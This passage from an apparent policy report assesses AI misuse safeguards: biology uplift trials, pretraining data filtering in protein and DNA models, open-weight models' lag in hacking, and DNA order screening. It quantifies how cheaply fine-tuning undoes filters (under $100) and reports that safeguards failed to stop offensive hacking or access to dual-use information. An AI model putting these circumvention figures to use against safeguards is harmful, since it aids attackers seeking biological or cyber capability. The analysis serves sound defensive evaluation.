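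Defences outside the model are also slow to build. The campaign against pirated software was quick because the card networks already had contracts with the banks and could fine them, but few other defences have similar leverage. Email scanners took a couple of decades to become good. Kapoor and Narayanan say wider resilience would require the US government to pass laws, find money and get its agencies to cooperate, and they call its record so far underwhelming. They understand why restrictions on AI companies are tempting by comparison, since a president can impose some of them alone and the burden falls mainly on the companies.

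They reply that restrictions would give defenders a few months at most, and that one cheaper training method could undo them. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions permanently, but a weaker one against using them now, when defenders are short of time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Timing is a problem for both sides, though. If a hospital needs three years to replace its oldest software, a one-year delay protects it only if the work began two years before the dangerous model appeared.

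## Is knowledge what an attacker lacks?

Restrictions on AI models give defenders more time only if attackers need information the models would provide. If most would-be attackers lack information, the first three stages (training-data filtering, refusal training and classifiers) matter most, because they limit what people can get from a model. If attackers can already find the information but lack materials, practical skill or an audience, suppliers, banks and platforms can do more to stop them.

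The answer depends on the harm. A lack of knowledge seldom stops fraudsters and propagandists, but it matters much more in hacking. People disagree most about biological weapons, which take both specialist knowledge and difficult laboratory work, so most of the experiments are about biology.

### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much using AI increases a person's ability to do harm, compared with the means they already had. Researchers also use the word for beneficial gains, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes. In a typical trial, researchers give some participants AI and the internet, give others only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. Assigning people at random makes it unlikely that the most able ones all end up in one group.

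*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends also testing the model alone. If the model does as well alone as people do with its help, those people may only be passing on its answers.

The result also depends on what the AI users are compared with. Reflection, which develops the open model Beam, compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, another open model. Each novice wrote a plan for a biological task, and graders looked for 14 things that a workable plan needs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's users scored lower, but the trial was too small for a statistically significant result. Such a comparison can suggest whether publishing Beam would add to the danger from models already available, but it can't show whether either model helps much more than a search engine does.

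### Plans on paper

In early 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a trial in which 15 teams planned a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 in the same year, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

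*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews both trials and reports a much larger one. Gupta and colleagues criticize earlier studies for differing in who counted as a non-expert, which parts of an attack were covered and how plans were scored. Under their framework, researchers settle these questions beforehand, along with how big an improvement has to be to count.

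They then had 527 people with a little relevant education write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used only the internet, and another also had an unreleased model from the start. A third group wrote plans without the model, then revised them with it in a second session. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI rated each one. The team counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

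The model passed this threshold only for radiological weapons. After the developer changed its training and content filter, the model stayed below the threshold when retested. There was no material uplift in biology, although experts rated 19 per cent of the AI-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction. Such instruction adds little if people can put together an equally good plan with a search engine.

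The threshold is demanding. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but did not help them revise old ones would fall below it, and in at least one field the two effects did go in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic limit. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate which ones would have worked.

### From the computer to the laboratory

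Two trials with models from about mid-2025 show how much the task matters. In the first, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had also tried four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

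The models often did even better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using them to their full potential. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

The second trial took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety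 classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The team had made assumptions about this share when planning the trial, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted it.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
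| Team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

AI users did make more progress on the intermediate steps, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 that the team tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The team combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it's weaker evidence than the main outcome.

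*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from studies with different designs, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 doesn't measure how much laboratory skill matters. Still, AI helped novices a great deal with problems on a screen and much less with laboratory work.

### What a null result can rule out

Hong and colleagues report the main outcome as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it:

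risk ratio = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. Because so few people finished, the trial had little power to narrow this range. It had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

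This trial is therefore good evidence against the very large effects that many people feared, but not proof that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory. A co-author, writing for the research group METR, says that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat (METR, 2026).

The participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photo for a model to examine, and people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. A determined attacker might spend months learning what these volunteers had to learn in eight weeks.

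In other ways, the volunteers had an easier task than an attacker would. They had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, and they did not have to combine their results into one complete project.

### People who already have training

Gupta and colleagues left out experts because they wanted to know whether a model creates new attackers, and experts may be able to plan an attack without the model. That suits their question, but it excludes people who could be dangerous with a little more help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that organised groups can pool their skills and equipment, while insiders can get around the checks that stop outsiders. States may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but even a small gain by a state could matter more.

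The evidence on trained people comes mostly from Anthropic, whose trials measure written work. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), experts using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and for Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97. Anthropic had set a threshold of 2 in advance. The Opus 4.5 trial had 10 people with the model and 11 without, so one unusually good or bad participant could have moved the ratio above 2. Outsiders cannot repeat these trials, and there is no standard method for running them.

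In April 2026 Anthropic reported a newer trial, in which biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol. Graders checked for 18 errors, each of which would have made the work fail. The 12 biologists using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would be hard to carry out.

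Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols by itself, which averaged 4.0 fatal errors. The biologists therefore seem to have added little to what the model could do alone, at least in writing protocols. A trial without a model-only group would miss this.

Anthropic's next exercise tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using AI, designed a way to protect crops from a hypothetical disease. Anthropic reported in June that two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

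Every team in these exercises had the model, so the exercises compare users with one another and do not measure how much the model adds to what people can find on the internet. Each had only five or six teams, so luck could easily affect the results. They suggest that a trained biologist with AI can now perform nearly as well as a specialist in a neighbouring field, which matters if the people to worry about are already trained.

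Training in biology still helps people use the model. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found order-of-magnitude mistakes in its advice, and doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. A novice with AI may therefore remain well behind a biologist with the same AI, even if both know far more than before.

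### Reports of real misuse

Developers also publish accounts of people misusing their models. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several scientists and state-backed research groups had used Claude to help with potentially dangerous biological research (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that Anthropic has also confirmed that users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. The same article says that quite a few scientists consider current precautions sufficient.

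Threat reports are a poor guide to who typically misuses AI, so the first of these reports is only weak evidence that people who misuse it in biology are often better trained than the volunteers in most trials. A company sees only the users of its own service, detects only some of the misuse there and chooses which cases to publish. People who run a downloaded model or hide their purpose well do not appear. Companies also have an interest in publishing cases that make their monitoring look effective. An increase in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

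These reports also lack a comparison group. They show that somebody used a model for a harmful purpose, but not that the person would have failed without it. A scientist who asked Claude about a dangerous experiment may already have known how to do it.

The hacking cases are more persuasive. In the largely automated intrusion of November 2025, the model supplied labour as well as advice. The attackers might still have managed without it, but they would have needed more people or more time. Even a skilled hacker can gain a lot from such labour, and a trial that tests only what novices know would not measure that gain.

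### Whether lack of skill will keep protecting people

Some experts expect laboratory work to remain a serious barrier because so much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A beginner may read in a protocol that cells should look healthy, but still has to learn what healthy cells look like. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach this better than text does.

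Robots can't yet do the lab work for an attacker. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a system that learns laboratory tasks mostly in simulation and was tested on a real robot in only four benchtop tasks. Contamination, varying chemicals and unexpected failures still leave a substantial gap between such tests and a machine that people would trust with a real experiment.

Others think this barrier is already weak. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on attackers' inexperience. They draw on about 60 years of laboratory experience among the scientists involved.

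The details of Active Site's trial support them more than its headline result does. The team had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Where the novices struggled most, bad information was part of the reason. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

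If many novices in the trial failed because the models' answers were misleading, such failures will become less common as models improve, and filters and classifiers will become more valuable. If the novices had failed only because they lacked hands-on skill, better models would help them little, and developers could worry less about what information the models contain.

Better advice in a transcript doesn't prove that people would succeed with it, because novices may still be unable to follow it. Developers are starting to test more than advice. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, on a way to test how well a model proposes and revises experiments that people carry out in a laboratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that another company measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could complete by itself. Reflection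 has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

The evidence favours the view that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little help in the laboratory. This may not be true of the models of late 2026, because they have changed in the respect that seems to have held the novices back. METR advises companies to prepare safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since good classifiers probably take months to develop.

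### A trial that could settle it

The most useful next step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and more people. If 6.6 per cent of novices still succeed without AI, then by a standard calculation researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They would need only about 80 per group to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, METR's example of a larger effect. A trial the size of Active Site's could therefore detect the larger rise, but detecting a doubling would take about four times as many people.

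A rise of 15 points would be strong evidence that novices had lacked information or coaching, and that safeguards on models could deny them something they need. If the upper end of the interval in a large trial were instead close to 1, lack of skill would look like the main obstacle, at least for those models. Researchers should set the threshold in advance, as Gupta and colleagues recommend. They should also include a group with some laboratory training, because a null result for novices would be weak evidence about people who can already do the work.

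An uplift trial could include another group that uses a model trained on filtered data. If this group did as well as the group with the full model, general coaching was what helped, and removing specialist texts would achieve little. If it did much worse, the missing facts mattered. No uplift trial has yet compared stages of the pipeline in this way. Such a trial would still not test whether an attacker could obtain materials such as synthetic DNA, because the organisers supply them.

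The main difficulty with such trials is time rather than money. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known set of biology test questions, but it took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models during that time. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. It notes that this suits releases a company can partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a closed model after a worrying result. The result will come too late if the model's weights are already public.

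## Which safeguards survive when a model can be downloaded?

When a company publishes a model's weights, only the safeguards built into those weights carry over to the downloaded copies. Of these, filtering the training data has so far taken the most effort to undo.

Open models also affect the value of safeguards on closed models. If an attacker can soon download an equally capable model, a classifier on a closed service only delays the attack. Supporters of classifiers can accept this and still think the delay justifies the small cost of running one. Critics can answer that the delay is too short to be useful.

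### How much time a closed model's filters buy

The Singapore statement estimates that open models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, a range that covers many abilities. Researchers measure the lag for a single ability by finding a closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counting the months between the two releases.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and also ran the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On the ranges it matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through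 most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model and $46 with GLM-5.2.

The estimated lag depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, was about 5 months behind on the institute's short hacking tasks. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it about 8 months behind across five subjects. The two agencies agree more closely about GLM-5.2, which both found similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

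In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with added filters. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that by 5 November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on networks. On that evidence, Fable 5's filters kept this level of hacking ability from the general public for five months at most.

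The filters were still useful in November, because by then Anthropic had stronger models to protect. If open models stay about five months behind closed ones, filters on closed models will always cover the latest five months of progress. But what attackers can do without a closed model keeps growing. In December AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the hacking ability of open models had risen.

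The institute treats the lag as time to prepare, much as Toner does with her adaptation buffers. Only people who know what is coming can use that time, which is a good reason to publish measurements of the lag.

### Protein models trained without viruses

In biology there is often no lag, because developers usually publish the weights of specialised biological models. These models are also small enough that a university group can afford to run and modify them. Their developers have mostly relied on filtering the training data to prevent misuse.

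A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. It can then help predict how a mutation will change a protein, which is useful for designing medicines and vaccines but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Some developers have therefore left viral proteins out of the training data.

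Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured what this achieves. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without filtering. They used four filters, each of which removed everything that the narrower ones did:

- proteins from viruses that infect humans
- proteins from viruses that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants
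- proteins from all viruses
- proteins from all viruses, plus closely related proteins from other organisms

The narrowest filter removed 0.11 per cent of the data and the widest 4.8 per cent. The team tested only the two widest filters on models with 3 billion parameters.

The team tested how well the models could predict hidden letters, rank mutations by their effect, and predict which distant parts of a protein touch when the chain folds. They compared the mutation rankings with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

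Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting hidden letters in viral proteins, but had almost no effect on other proteins. On the other two tests, it hurt only the larger models. The table shows how far the filtered models fell below unfiltered ones on viral proteins, and what it cost to restore their letter predictions to the unfiltered level. The costs are based on the team's price of $4 an hour for a specialised chip.

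| Model size (parameters) | Fall in mutation score | Fall in accuracy at predicting contacts | Computing cost of undoing the widest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | Not significant | 1.6 points | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.07 | 1.7 points | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.12 | 2.8 points | $47 to $79 |

The effect grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest model and the largest, the unfiltered version's mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the score of the version trained without viruses rose by 0.071, or 36 per cent as much. On other proteins, the filtered version gained 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford found the same trend in models of ordinary text, as did Roland's group, which is encouraging for filtering larger models.

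In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as much data as the narrowest but impaired the prediction of letters in viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. A filter that removed data on only some viruses left the model's knowledge of others mostly intact, so a developer could target particular viruses and keep the model useful for research on the rest.

However, one family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's average loss in letter prediction. It was also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions had become worse. So for most viruses, the study doesn't show that a filter removes the ability that matters most for misuse.

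To test how long the effect would last, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. This restored almost all the lost performance. The case that needed the most computing took 12 to 20 hours on a single chip and used less than half a per cent as much data as the original training. The models became slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on viral ones.

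The team seems optimistic in suggesting that the cost, which rose with every increase in model size, could become a real obstacle in much larger models. The cost rose roughly three to six times between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, but the larger model needs about four times as much computing per token anyway. Most of the increase may therefore be the ordinary expense of training a larger model, which an attacker able to run such a model could probably afford.

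The results may understate or overstate the filter's value. The team trained each model only once, and for less time than the original models of this type, and its measurements suggest that longer training would make the filter more effective. It also chose a family of models that is relatively poor at predicting viral proteins. All three tests measure prediction, and nobody has yet worked out how much a better score would help someone do harm.

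### A genome model that relearned from near relatives

An earlier study reached a similar result with Evo 2, an open model that reads DNA. When choosing its training data, its developers had left out viruses that infect organisms with a cell nucleus. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the missing viruses, then tested it on related viruses they had held back.

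The results depended heavily on how closely the viruses were related. When the team held back one species and trained on others from the same genus, the model learned to predict the missing species as well as it predicted ordinary DNA. This took 0.72 chip-hours, or about $3 at Maiwald's price. When the team held back a whole genus, much longer training reduced the model's uncertainty by only about 20 per cent in one case and made no significant difference in another.

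Evo 2 also became better at ranking mutations. After 28.9 chip-hours of fine-tuning, which cost about $116, its average score rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That is still low, but close to the score of a protein model trained on unfiltered data. Wei and colleagues found useful information about mutations in Evo 2's internal signals before any fine-tuning, so some of this ability had survived the filter. Their comparison is less exact than Maiwald's because the unfiltered model was a different type of model.

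Both studies suggest that an attacker needs data on the right viruses or their close relatives. Controlling access to this data is therefore one possible intervention, and Maiwald and colleagues call their results encouraging for such controls. But they note that most of the relevant protein data is already public, so the controls would work best for data that scientists have yet to publish.

### Thousands of steps for less than $100

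O'Brien's team described its filtered language models as resistant because they withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the same filter would cost less than $100. Both statements can be true, because each step costs very little:

cost of computing = number of steps × cost of a step

Maiwald's team estimated that a run of 10,000 steps takes about 10 chip-hours. At $5 an hour for a somewhat newer chip, the run costs about $50, or half a cent a step. Undoing a safeguard that fails after 300 steps would cost $1.50 on the same model. The filter therefore raises the price more than thirtyfold, a large improvement over other methods, but $50 is still a small sum.

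The estimate is a little too low for a complete reversal, because O'Brien's filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps. Larger models also cost more to train. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, 15 times as many as O'Brien's models have. If it needed the same amount of text, the computing would cost at least $750, and the attacker would have to spread its 2.8 trillion parameters across many chips.

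Researchers can use the same arithmetic to set a target. If suppression during pretraining raised the $50 cost twentyfold, as it did for Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, it would come to $1,000. A thousandfold increase would bring it to $50,000, which would deter most individuals but not a well-funded group.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

All these experiments assume that the developer's safeguard works until somebody removes it. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking.

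Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on about 20. On a simulated company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. The test network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

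The comparison covers only ability, because the agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on when the public uses those models. According to TechInformed, Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under a licence that lets people modify and distribute them.

Moonshot took more care with K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed hacking ability rising steadily as it trained the model further. It traced the rise to security material in the data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, then removed both from the version it planned to publish, keeping the general programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

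*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The filtered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0 per cent of tasks, a similar version without the filtering solved 90.5 per cent, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent. The unfiltered version therefore gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and filtering removed about a sixth of that gain.

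Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with more training, so the filter came too late to affect what Kimi K3 had already learned. The result therefore doesn't show that filtering can't work for hacking, though it does fit the view that hacking is hard to filter because so much of it is ordinary programming.

UK AISI's December test is the first independent evidence on the published model. It used three new simulated networks with better security than the earlier ones. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one of them in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Neither model finished the hardest network. Differences this small could easily be luck, but they support the institute's conclusion that the models are about equal.

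Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that the testers used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it but switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack with it cost about $42. The testers couldn't measure how much K3.1 Pro's filter had helped because they had no version without it. Whatever the filter achieved, an attacker who wants this level of ability doesn't have to pay anything to undo it.

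### What the price leaves out

Supporters of filtering object that $50 or $80 covers only the computing. Maiwald's team left out the cost of finding and preparing the data, and acknowledged that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. If preparing the data takes an engineer two weeks at $5,000 a week, the total is over $10,000, and computing is less than 1 per cent of it. If the data is secret or hard to recognise, the attacker might also need an expert, who may know much of what the filter removed.

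This is a good reason to count the whole cost, but skill is becoming less of a barrier, since the AI agents that run O'Brien's experiments could do the same for an attacker. Also, only one person has to do the work and spend the $10,000. Once somebody publishes a retrained copy, everyone else can download it for free, as already happens with versions of open models that don't refuse. The expense therefore protects people mainly if those who can pay it don't share the result.

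Another reply is that open models help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the risk-assessment group SaferAI, called this overstated, because criminals who extort hospitals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

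A defender that isn't allowed to send confidential code to another company needs a model that runs on its own computers, and trusted access to a closed service doesn't provide one. But the case for publishing models is strongest for organisations with the staff to repair the flaws they find, and hospitals often lack such staff.

Supporters of caution also point out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 and add better defences. Moonshot can improve its next model, but copies of K3.1 Pro will stay as they are, and any method someone later discovers for getting more out of them will work on every copy. A developer that waits, by contrast, can still publish later.

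Waiting prevents little harm if an equally capable model is already public. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the hacking test, more than the filtered K3.1 Pro. This is a reasonable defence of a single release, but it works less well as a general rule, because every developer can cite the others' models while open models as a whole keep getting more capable. Moonshot's rule of staying behind the best closed models has the same problem, since those models improve every few months and the rule sets no limit on how dangerous an open model may become.

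### A test before publication

Much of the disagreement is about facts that a developer could establish before it releases the weights. It would give an independent team three models: the filtered one it plans to publish, an otherwise identical one without the filter, and the best open model already available. The team would try to get the most dangerous performance it could from each, by fine-tuning or any other means, with total budgets of, say, $100, $10,000 and $1 million. The budgets should include wages, and the team should have to find its own data, so that the results show how much data and skill add to the cost.

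If the filtered model matched the unfiltered version after $100 of work, the developer should decide whether to publish as though there were no filter. If it was still well behind after $10,000, the filter would protect against individuals and small groups, though perhaps not against states. If even the unfiltered model did no better than the open model already available, publishing would add little danger with or without the filter. The team would also have to test the filtered model on ordinary work in nearby subjects, since a filter that withstands every attack may still make the model too much less useful to researchers.

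Training an unfiltered version of a very large model is expensive, but a developer could train several smaller pairs of filtered and unfiltered models, as Maiwald's team did, and check whether the filter becomes harder to undo as models get larger. Moonshot already had both versions of K3.1 Pro, but its published scores compare them only as trained, so it is still unknown how the 9.5-point gap would change after someone tried to close it. The British and American institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before its weights were due, so an outside test can fit into a normal release schedule. A full set of attacks would take longer, and the developer would have to agree beforehand to withhold the weights if the results were bad.

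## Can screening of DNA orders stop biological misuse?

A DNA supplier can still refuse a dangerous order from an attacker who has removed a downloaded model's safeguards by retraining it. Screening stops the attacker only if enough suppliers recognise the order as dangerous and refuse it.

### Why biosecurity specialists chose DNA

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, whose order encodes the instructions for making proteins. Some viruses carry their genes in RNA, a close relative, and both molecules are called nucleic acids. Biologists once had to get a gene from an organism that carried it. Now they can send the sequence, the order of the bases, to a company that makes the DNA and mails it to them. Biologists use this DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies.

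In 2002 scientists built a poliovirus from its published sequence. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first efforts to prevent misuse to that experiment. The experiment cost $300,000, while the genetic material alone would now cost less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds screening tools and campaigns for mandatory screening, wrote the IFP guide.

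Sentinel Bio and its partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, whereas restricting a particular laboratory animal would affect only a few kinds of threat. A DNA order also reveals far more about its purpose than an order for pipettes. Good-quality, gene-length DNA is hard to make at home, so about 200 companies supply it.

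Synthetic DNA therefore meets most of the conditions for a useful chokepoint. Wormuth, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, describes buying it as the moment when "digital ideas become physical reality". But there are 200 companies to persuade, compared with the three banks that handled most of the payments for spam. Persuading them one at a time would be slow, so supporters of screening want laws.

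### What a supplier checks

Screening begins with software that compares the ordered sequence with a large database. The software flags the order if the closest match is a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) likens this to a rule-out test, which is meant to confirm with high confidence that an order is harmless. Such a test has to flag some harmless orders as well.

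The supplier also checks the customer. Its staff may look up the person's employer and publications and search sanctions lists. These checks matter because an order that would be alarming from a stranger may be routine from a vaccine laboratory. When the software flags an order, a specialist considers both the sequence and the customer, asks for an explanation if necessary, and decides whether to ship. The supplier can report a suspicious order to the authorities. It also keeps records, which may help investigators trace misused DNA even if the original check failed.

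In 2009, leading DNA suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure for checking orders, keeping records and reporting, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. By 2025 the consortium had 40 members in 10 countries, according to *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025).

DNA suppliers have long asked governments to specify which sequences are dangerous, but no government had done so in enough detail by mid-2026. A voluntary group of suppliers, software developers and scientists has started the work, sorting more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

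The definition of what to flag greatly affects the number of false alarms. In one data set, *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* (2024) found that extending the checks beyond the pathogens and toxins on the official US control list multiplied the number of flagged sequences by 4.5. A supplier that flagged 1 per cent of 100,000 orders under the narrow definition would have 1,000 to review. With the same increase, it would have 4,500, possibly none of them from an attacker. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the supplier Twist Bioscience, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins (Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*).

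### Orders that should have raised questions

In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether DNA suppliers would question suspicious orders. Most shipped material they should have questioned. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the researchers received all the genetic material for a dangerous virus and called the result alarming.

Sentinel Bio's guide reports that specialists hotly debated the method of a 2025 study with similar findings. Its writers took part in one unpublished test and reviewed two others, and they say these confirmed that screening across the industry was too weak to stop a determined person. Outsiders can't check this, because the organisers withheld the results to avoid exposing weaknesses. But even on a fairly generous reading, the 2024 test is evidence against relying on voluntary screening. The suppliers already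 had software that could detect known dangerous sequences. Many of the failures must therefore have come from not using it or not following up on what it found.

### AI-designed proteins and a ten-month repair

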